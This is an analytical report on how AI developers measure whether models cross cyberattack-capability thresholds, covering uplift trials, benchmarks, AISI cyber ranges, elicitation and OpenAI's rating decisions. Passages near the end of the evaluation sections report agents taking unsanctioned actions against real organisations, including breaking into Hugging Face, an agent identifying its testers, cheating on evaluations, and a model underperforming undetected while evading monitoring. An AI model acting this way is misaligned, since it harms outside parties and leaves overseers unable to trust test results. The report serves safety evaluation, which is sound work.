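Halving the effect from 20 points to 10 more than triples the required size of the trial. Cheating also makes a larger trial necessary, because it shrinks the measured effect. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly used the model, the trial in the first row would need about 152 people per group instead of 81.

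Comparing all its participants at once, the RAND trial would have had about a 78% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 20% to 40%. If half of them were novices, it had only about a 49% chance of detecting the same rise among novices alone. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, most of which were not about cyberattacks, had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, has about a 63% chance of detecting that rise. A developer that treated a null result from any of these comparisons as proof of safety could easily be wrong, even if the model doubled attackers' success rate.

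Difficult tasks are also a problem because nobody in either group may succeed. If 40 people with the model all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence), or about 700 successful attackers out of 10,000 people of similar skill. The results on the harder chains in the RAND trial therefore cannot rule out a small but important effect.

The draft hospital-network threshold from the discussion of how developers word their thresholds would be expensive to test. It specifies teams of three graduates and a 20-percentage-point difference in success rates. If 10% of the comparison teams succeed, just showing that a 20-point effect is not due to chance would take about 62 teams in each of the two groups, or 372 graduates working for up to four weeks each.

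### Getting more evidence from each person

Graded scores can make a trial more sensitive than pass-or-fail scores, which treat someone who nearly completed an attack the same as someone who never started. Meta's four phases and the understanding rate of Basque and colleagues both record this difference. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which reuses their measure, notes that it distinguished self-described experts from novices, which suggests it reflects real skill.

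Researchers can also have each person work both with and without the model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this design to study how people repair software flaws. Each participant repairs two programs by hand and two with AI, and can use the web throughout. Some participants repair a given program by hand and others repair it with AI, so an easy program can't favour one condition. If the model improves scores by half a standard deviation, a trial with two separate groups needs about 126 people in total to detect the improvement. A trial that tests each person in both conditions needs only about 32 if people's scores with and without the model have a correlation of 0.5. Such a trial should also vary which condition comes first, which Meta's didn't.

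Giving each person more tasks adds less information than it seems to, because someone who does well on one task will probably do well on the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between one person's results, 40 people who each do four tasks provide about as much information as 64 people who each do one. Analyzing the 160 results as if they came from 160 separate people would make chance differences look significant.

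A graded score can also exaggerate the danger. The RAND novices gained most on the first questions, but an attacker who completes only the first steps does little harm. Such a gain is better evidence that the model has reached an alert level than that it has crossed its threshold.

### From a measured gain to "meaningful uplift"

How large a gain looks in a trial depends on whether researchers report it as a difference or a ratio. An 18-point rise in the success rate could be from 2% to 20%, which is ten times the original rate, or from 60% to 78%, which is 1.3 times. Trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons often report ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which the uplift was 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Without the success rates, a reader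 can't tell whether a ratio of 2.53 means a rise from 1% to 2.5% or from 35% to 89%.

Time savings are ambiguous in the same way. Saving nine minutes per phase matters a lot in a one-hour exercise but hardly at all in a 400-hour attack, unless the saving grows with the length of the work. A novice who finishes 2.2 times faster saves about 55% of the time, far below the tenfold cost cut in Magic's threshold, although Magic's figure applies to experts. The 18-point gain on RAND's easiest chain is just below the 20 points in the draft hospital threshold, but its margin of error extends well above 20, and the chain was a different and probably easier target than the one in the threshold.

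Even an exact measurement of the gain wouldn't settle whether it is "meaningful". Suppose that 1,000 novices each attempt one attack and that the model raises their success rate by 18 percentage points, which adds 180 successful attacks. If each one costs its victim $10,000, the extra harm is $1.8 million, but if each one costs $10 million, it is $1.8 billion. The trial measures only the 18-point increase, so judging the gain also requires an estimate of the harm and a limit on how much is acceptable. A developer can at most decide before seeing the results how large a gain will count as meaningful.

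The participants may also be poor substitutes for attackers. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit malicious people and must use students or professionals, who have different motives. Skill with AI matters as well. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which people with little hacking skill but a lot of AI skill scored competitively, while people with moderate hacking skill who were new to AI solved few challenges. A trial of people who rarely use AI will therefore underestimate what attackers can do after a few months of practice. Because a threshold has to remain valid for as long as people can use the model, a developer could train participants first to reduce this error.

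A trial also covers only a few ways to attack. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others. For example, a trial that asked novices to write ransomware could miss a model that mainly helps them build a worm.

### Trials that finish too late

The RAND trial ended in January 2026, and its results were out of date by the time RAND published them on 28 May. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person intervened only to deal with programs that had stopped responding. Most of the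 human participants in the RAND trial, who were given eight hours and the chatbots of 2025, had failed the harder challenges.

This test used AI agents and no new human participants, so it doesn't give a new uplift figure. Nobody was defending the practice machines, and in one case a model saved time by using progress that an earlier model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. The result supports that assumption for systems like those tested, but real attackers may also have to avoid defenders who are watching. The result does clearly show that a null result can become outdated within months. Anyone who had used the RAND trial in May to justify weaker safeguards for the newest models would have been relying on evidence about much less capable models.

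Models can change during a trial. A researcher preparing a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens halfway through a trial, the results reflect a mixture of two models. Developers can prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

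Developers could save time by reusing the comparison group's results and recruiting only new people for each new model, but people get better at using AI, so groups tested six months apart may also differ in skill. It is quicker to run the new model alone on the trial's tasks first. If it solves them with instructions any beginner could write, the developer doesn't need to wait months for a trial to show that beginners can do the same. If it fails, a trial is still worthwhile, because a person might supply the step the model misses.

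## Measuring what a model can do by itself

In an automated test, a model works alone on a set of tasks, so testers can repeat the test for every new version. These tests directly measure the ability that matters for a threshold on autonomous attacks, but they are less conclusive for a threshold on how much a model helps beginners.

The main types of test differ in how much of a real attack they reproduce.

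| Test | What the model receives | What testers score | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Questions about security, often multiple choice | Share of correct answers | Knowledge, but not the ability to use it |
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A vulnerable program or machine, and tools | Whether the model retrieves the hidden text | One skill, in isolation |
| Exploit benchmark | Real software with a real flaw | Whether it finds the flaw or makes use of it | Skill at a likely bottleneck |
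| Cyber range | A simulated network and a goal | Steps completed, and whether it reaches the goal | Ability to carry out a whole attack on that kind of network |

### Questions, puzzles and exploits

Question sets are the easiest tests to run and the least useful for setting a threshold. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) objects that multiple-choice scores change with the format of the prompt and have little connection with real attacks. A model can explain why a kind of encryption is weak without being able to break it. A low score is also poor evidence of safety, because a model with internet access can look up facts it lacks.

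Capture-the-flag puzzles require the model to act as an agent, running commands and reading the results until it submits the hidden text or runs out of time. Scoring is automatic and hard to dispute, unlike another model's grading of malicious code.

AISI sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 18 puzzles for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in security, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. These levels make it easier to compare a score with a threshold. For example, a model that solves only apprentice puzzles is little help to the moderately skilled attacker in Amazon's threshold, who could probably solve them unaided. AISI's *Our evaluation of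 Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved expert puzzles 73% of the time. No model could complete puzzles at that level before April 2025.

However, a puzzle always has a solution, and the agent is told what to look for, while a real attacker may search for weeks and find nothing. Each puzzle also tests only a few skills. Irregular built *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of longer attack scenarios, because models often do well at single tasks but fail when they have to carry out tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. This pattern suggests that single-task tests overestimate the risk of a real operation, since a model that can do every part of an attack but not the whole will look more dangerous in puzzles than it is. Irregular draws the opposite conclusion, that these tests underestimate the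 risk.

Exploit benchmarks use real software. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI has cited CVE-Bench and Anthropic has cited CyberGym. These tests are especially relevant to worms, because the exploit is the hardest part of a worm to build. But testers usually choose known flaws, so that they know what a correct answer looks like. A high score then shows that a model can attack unpatched machines, as NotPetya did, but not that it can find zero-days, which is one of the two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical level.

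Scores also depend on what the model is allowed to examine. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that XBOW, a security company, had ten experts test how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer with access to source code. It did worse without access to the running system than without the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code. A developer that tests a model on source code alone may therefore underestimate how much the model could help an attacker who can run a copy of the software.

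### The British cyber ranges

In a cyber range, the agent has to combine these skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

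The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier Mythos got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure to finish the range was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

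Ten attempts are too few for close comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos had the same true success rate on The Last Ones, there would still be about a 37% chance of a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved.

Completion rates can also rise suddenly. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent with a 90% chance of completing each one would finish only 3.4% of the time and would probably fail all ten attempts. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a model that never finishes into one that often does. The average number of steps completed rises earlier, so it is a better basis for an alert level.

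The biggest omission from both ranges is active defenders. Nobody monitors the network, no security software blocks the agent, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI also deliberately put flaws in the networks, and the attack begins after someone has already gained access. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's thresholds specify hardened targets, so these results were not enough to show that a model had crossed them.

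### A range with some defences

AISI has since built harder ranges, and in December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has security software on its machines, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and reserves a separate computer for the most powerful accounts. Nobody planted a route in, and the agents were told to take control of the research section's Windows machines and had to work out how.

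GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy's security software worked automatically, but there was still no security team or AI system to investigate the attack and respond. AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections that did not work well on simulated machines. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services.

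Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result therefore resembles OpenAI's Critical level, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal, but it meets that description only if a network without a response team counts as hardened.

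The result is only indirect evidence about malware. The models took over a network with security software, but a completed run doesn't show whether their tools evaded that software or the models avoided the machines where it would have caught them. Testers could find out by recording every program the models run and whether the software flags it. This would measure evasion during a real attack rather than in a separate test.

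### Getting the best out of a model

A low score may mean that a model lacks the skill or that testers did not bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation. It is especially important in computer security, because attackers usually know at once whether an attack has worked and can keep improving their methods until an attack succeeds.

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no outside help. They tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a coding model that anyone can download, on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58% of the puzzles with one attempt at each. The researchers raised this to over 81%, or about eight more puzzles, by spending less than $36 on eight hours with an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI.

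Much of the gain depends on having several attempts. The 58% is for a single attempt, while the largest improvements were for targets that an attacker can reset and attack again, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. The model was also small and the puzzles easy, so a frontier model might gain more or less than 40%. But the result shows that testing an agent with a single attempt and standard tools can badly underestimate what it can do.

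Wei and colleagues found that evaluators had often allowed only a few attempts. OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts per task for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes allowed 10 for o1. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the attempts per task and the actions per attempt until the score stops rising, then publishing evidence that it has stopped.

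Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has made *n* attempts at a task and succeeded *c* times, the estimate is:

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With two successes in 12 attempts, pass@1 is 17% and pass@5 is 1 − 252/792, or 68%. Evaluators then average the results over all tasks.

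Two models with the same average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) can differ in how many tasks they solve when given more attempts. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every task half the time. With ten attempts, the first model still solves 50% of the tasks, but the second solves 99.9%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures "reach", the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of five attempts, separately from "reliability", how often it solves the tasks within its reach. On AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles, newer models were better on both measures, and most of the improvement was on harder puzzles.

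The length of each attempt, which testers limit in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), also matters. McFadyen and colleagues analysed ten models on 71 puzzles with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and every model was still improving at the limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newer Mythos, which levelled off after completing most of the steps.

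On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of ordinary programming, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the score. A developer that uses coding scores as an early filter for cyber ability could therefore miss how much an attacker gains by letting a model run longer.

AISI sometimes sets a low token limit so that it can compare models over time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest puzzles every time, and without the limit it also solved the sixth every time. The low limit is reasonable for tracking progress but not for showing that a model is below a threshold. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets to show what attackers with little money could do as well as what well-funded groups could do.

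Testers also need to remove the developer's safeguards and give the model the resources an attacker would have. AISI switches off the filters that detect cyberattacks and gives some models access to the open internet. This makes the tests more realistic but also more dangerous. In July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. A developer may therefore have to accept weaker elicitation until it can contain the model securely.

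### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's tasks or solutions. The model can then reproduce an answer without being able to solve a similar problem it has never seen. The Frontier Model Forum warns that published solutions may account for some success on capture-the-flag puzzles. Testers can check for contamination by writing new puzzles of equal difficulty and keeping them private. If a model solves 90% of the public puzzles but only 50% of the private ones, the lower figure is the better estimate of its skill.

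Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a danger. It can also make a test useless by pushing every model's score towards 100%. This problem, called saturation, also happens when models really improve.

When a test is saturated, testers can no longer use it to separate models above a threshold from those below. Two models may both solve every puzzle even though only one can attack a hardened network. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest puzzles on every attempt, even with the low token limit. Sperisen and colleagues suggest that capture-the-flag puzzles may be approaching saturation and want future tests to include active defenders. A saturated test can still help identify weak models, because a model that fails the easy puzzles is unlikely to succeed on a hardened network.

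A test can also be too hard to show how close models are to passing it. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so there were no intermediate completion rates to warn developers. Developers need several ranges of increasing difficulty, so that at least one gives scores between zero and 100%, and they need to build a harder range before models master the hardest existing one.

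These scores are also misleading if a model doesn't attempt the task as intended. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's countermeasures. A model that recognizes a test could look safe by deliberately performing worse than it can. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating inflates a model's score, because a model that finds a shortcut gets credit for a skill it did not use. Neither finding shows that a model has hidden a dangerous ability, but testers need to read the records of what an agent did as well as its score.

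### How many failures rule out an ability

Even an honest, well-elicited model may fail ten times in a row by bad luck. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, provided that the attempts are independent. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

> highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For ten failures the bound is 26%. The table also shows what the bound would mean for an attacker who can try 20 times.

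| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 569 | 0.53% | 10% |

Ten failed attempts therefore do little to rule out a dangerous model. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten, but it gives an attacker who tries 20 times an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of at least one success.

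Showing that a model has an ability takes far fewer attempts. Three successes in ten are enough to conclude, with the same confidence, that the true rate is at least 9%. An attacker with 20 tries would then have at least an 84% chance of succeeding against networks like The Last Ones. Perfect scores also need to be reported with the number of attempts, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

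The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as an account that locks after several wrong passwords. An attacker gets only one try at a target whose defenders notice the first failure, but an attacker who doesn't care which organization to attack can try 20 different ones. More tries help only if the model fails for different reasons each time, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries.

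### A pass rate with a budget

A threshold for autonomous attacks has to state a pass rate, a number of attempts and a budget, and each affects the others. Suppose a developer decides that an attacker with *m* tries must have at most a chance *q* of succeeding at least once. To rule out a higher chance with 95% confidence, it needs this many failures without a success:

> n = m × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

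If *q* is 10%, the test needs 29 failed attempts for an attacker with one try and 569 for an attacker with 20 tries. At $429 per attempt, GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those tests would cost about $12,000 and $244,000. A large developer can afford either, but it would need many copies of the range to run 569 attempts in a reasonable time.

The attacker's budget determines the number of tries. An attacker at level 2 on RAND's scale can spend $10,000 on an operation, enough for 20 tries at $500 each. A threshold with illustrative figures could then read:

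The model crosses this threshold if an attacker with $10,000 would have more than a 10% chance of using it to take over at least one of the test networks without further human help. The developer tests the model without safeguards and with the best tools it can provide. The networks have current patches, security software and a team that responds to alerts. At $500 per attempt, $10,000 pays for 20 attempts, so the model is below the threshold if its success rate is no more than 0.53% per attempt. The developer may report that it is below the threshold only after 569 attempts without a success.

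A single success would not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but to rule that out, the developer would then need about 900 attempts in total with no other success. If the model succeeds more often, the developer can stop early and add safeguards.

An attacker might also do better with 10 attempts at $1,000 each than with 20 at $500. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into more, shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the model's earlier actions change its environment, as they do in a network attack. The developer should therefore test several ways of dividing the $10,000 and use the result from the most dangerous one.

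The draft states the attacker's budget in dollars because a limit in tokens would not reflect changes in price. If the cost of an attempt falls from $500 to $100, the same $10,000 buys 100 tries instead of 20, and a model with a success rate of 0.53% per try gives the attacker a 41% chance of at least one success instead of 10%. A model that was below the threshold on release could cross it later without any change in its abilities, so the developer would have to repeat the calculation when prices fall.

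## Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold

Test results rarely all agree. A model may solve every hacking puzzle and still fail on a real network, so someone, usually at the developer, has to weigh the evidence and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's members each decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient. At Google DeepMind, cybersecurity experts review the test results and decide whether a model has reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough for release and the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on that model's tests and safeguards.

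### Ruling in and ruling out

A developer can wait to add extra safeguards until it has shown that a model is above the threshold (a rule-in), or it can add them unless it has shown that the model is below it (a rule-out). The choice matters when the evidence is inconclusive. If experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, a developer that waits for a rule-in releases it without the extra safeguards, while one that requires a rule-out adds them.

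Which standard is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *M* the cost of releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards work, adding them is cheaper on average when:

> p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If unnecessary safeguards cost $100 million and a missed danger costs $2 billion, the developer should add safeguards once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds about 5%. Waiting until it is 95% sure would make sense only if a false alarm cost 19 times as much as a missed danger, which is hard to defend for thresholds that concern catastrophes.

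False alarms still do harm, much of it to defenders. Defenders need to know whether a flaw is exploitable when deciding what to fix first, but with its ordinary safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completes only 2.4% of requests to demonstrate this. It completes 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Ruling out that a model has crossed the threshold can also be impossible, since excluding even a small success rate may take hundreds of failed attempts. A developer that insisted on certainty would have to treat nearly every strong model as dangerous.

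Google DeepMind includes a safety margin in its decisions to allow for the limits of its tests and its understanding of attacks, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it formally labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly. The label can be temporary. The company at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons, but concluded after further analysis that the model had not.

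### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear operators and railways have long used them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could write one for the risk of cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which is an argument that a model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. Developers already relied on this reasoning when they cited low test scores, but they rarely wrote out the steps.

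The template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides it into narrower claims until testers can check each one. It first separates familiar attacks from novel ones. Testers cannot check for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer has to monitor use after release, revise the safety case if something new appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly.

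For familiar attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The AI model fails if it lets this person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill level up. Goemans and colleagues say developers should test at least the easiest dangerous scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

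Testers can't attack real infrastructure, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that should predict success at real attacks. The table lays out the remaining steps of the argument. The malware column is an illustration and does not come from the template.

| Step | Example in the template | Possible version for malware | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Non-expert exploits flaws in infrastructure | Non-expert writes malware that evades detection | Governments may keep the most relevant methods secret |
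| Proxy tasks | Puzzles on finding flaws and on exploiting them | Programs that testers run against current security products | Evaluators may choose tasks the model does badly, or miss how skills combine |
| Failing score | What an apprentice achieves unaided | What an apprentice achieves in the same time | People in a study may lack attackers' motives |
| Test | The model works alone while a person oversees it | The same | Testers may not bring out its full ability, or it may underperform deliberately |

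Goemans and colleagues call these weak points defeaters and want developers to list them along with remedies. Monitoring has defeaters too. Harm may spread faster than the developer can react. The developer also has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, and it can't withdraw one whose weights it has published.

The template treats each claim as simply true or false, while acknowledging that this is unrealistic. If an argument needs six independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all six are true is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%, which leaves about a one in four chance that at least one is false.

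Deliberate underperformance on tests has become a more serious concern since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues thought models very unlikely to be capable of it. In 2026, OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newest model is much more aware of being tested than earlier ones, although the effect on its results is unclear. Underperformance weakens evidence that a model is below the threshold much more than evidence that it has crossed it, because a model can hide an ability but can't produce a working exploit for an unknown flaw without having that ability.

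### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company applied the label as a precaution, so it was already using something closer to the rule-out standard for its High level.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and judged it below Critical. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, the model found flaws and produced some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI conceded that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It treated Sol as High, which its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirmed in July.

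This is a short inability argument that uses two browsers as the proxy tasks. It addresses only one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, the one on zero-day exploits for many hardened systems. The other condition concerns whole attacks. The announcement says that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks", but an unreliable model can still succeed often enough to be dangerous.

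In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so a model without that rating had helped to compromise a real company. The incident was a reason to re-examine the whole-attack condition, though it does not prove that the rating was wrong, because the definition of Critical requires a hardened target and a novel strategy. On 7 August OpenAI still described Sol as High.

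That day's announcement was mainly about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical ability. This doubt alone led OpenAI to put testing in isolated environments, restrict Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthen protection of the weights and monitor all uses of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

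On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" made less practical difference than the August decision because the strictest internal controls were already in place. But it committed OpenAI to a stronger factual claim, which outsiders can compare with the evidence.

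### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's most striking figure is Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. This score is also the weakest evidence for the decision, because none of the flaws is a zero-day, the model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and the target is V8 rather than a complete browser. Some of the flaws may also have been in Astra's training data, which OpenAI acknowledges may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different known flaw recalled from training.

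The company then built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than Sol did, while producing far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. The zero-days are more convincing evidence than the perfect score, because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had reported. But both tests concern the same kind of software.

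The best evidence comes from tests of Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or directions.

Astra produced a complete browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model combined several flaws to take control, while the company's system card reports that it used one.

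The table compares these results with the condition on zero-day exploits.

| Part of the definition | Evidence for it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Complete exploits for both systems | Little |
| All severity levels | Full control of the operating system, and commands run outside the browser's protective barrier | One attack needs an account on the machine, and the other needs a user to open a file |
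| Many systems | Two hardened systems, and many others with less protection | Two is a small number |
| Hardened | Official browser release and a hardened operating system | Outside testers saw no success against fully hardened targets |
| Real-world critical systems | Widely used software | Neither is, for example, a power station's control system |
| No human intervention | Experts gave no technical help | They noticed the missing browser protections and asked Astra to continue |

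### Whether two systems are "many"

Two successes are not enough on their own to establish "many". Even if Astra had succeeded on both of two randomly chosen systems, its true success rate on similar systems could be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI did not choose the systems at random, and it does not report the number of failures on other hardened targets.

However, browsers and operating systems are among the most closely examined software in the world, so a model that can break them can probably break a good deal of other software. Other tests support this. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in the company's internal systems, and Sol broke one. All but one of the 22 flaws were zero-days. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Astra's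 successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One allowed anyone to read and change data in a widely used database without logging in.

Irregular's results also contain the best reason for doubt. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite. However, Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's test environments also had no access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI's agents could use the web. The published evidence therefore shows zero-day exploits in many real systems and in at least two hardened ones, but it is an extrapolation to say that Astra can produce them in many hardened systems.

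Results on the whole-attack condition also somewhat support the decision, because meeting either condition is enough. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer operations, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. In AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy, Astra later took over the network in every completed run, although no security team was defending it.

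OpenAI was right to apply the label even though the evidence falls slightly short of the wording. In August it could not rule out Critical ability, and the complete exploits made ruling it out even less plausible. Waiting until the model had broken ten hardened systems would have delayed the decision and increased the number of dangerous exploits. Applying the label unnecessarily would have cost the company money and inconvenienced defenders, but wrongly withholding it could have helped somebody attack systems that millions of people use.

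The definition doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and this matters more for later models. If two systems are enough for Astra, two should be enough for the next model, but the definition would let OpenAI require ten. A rival that wanted to avoid the label could require even more. OpenAI could fix this by stating how many systems are enough, how testers should choose them, and how many failures would count against a finding.

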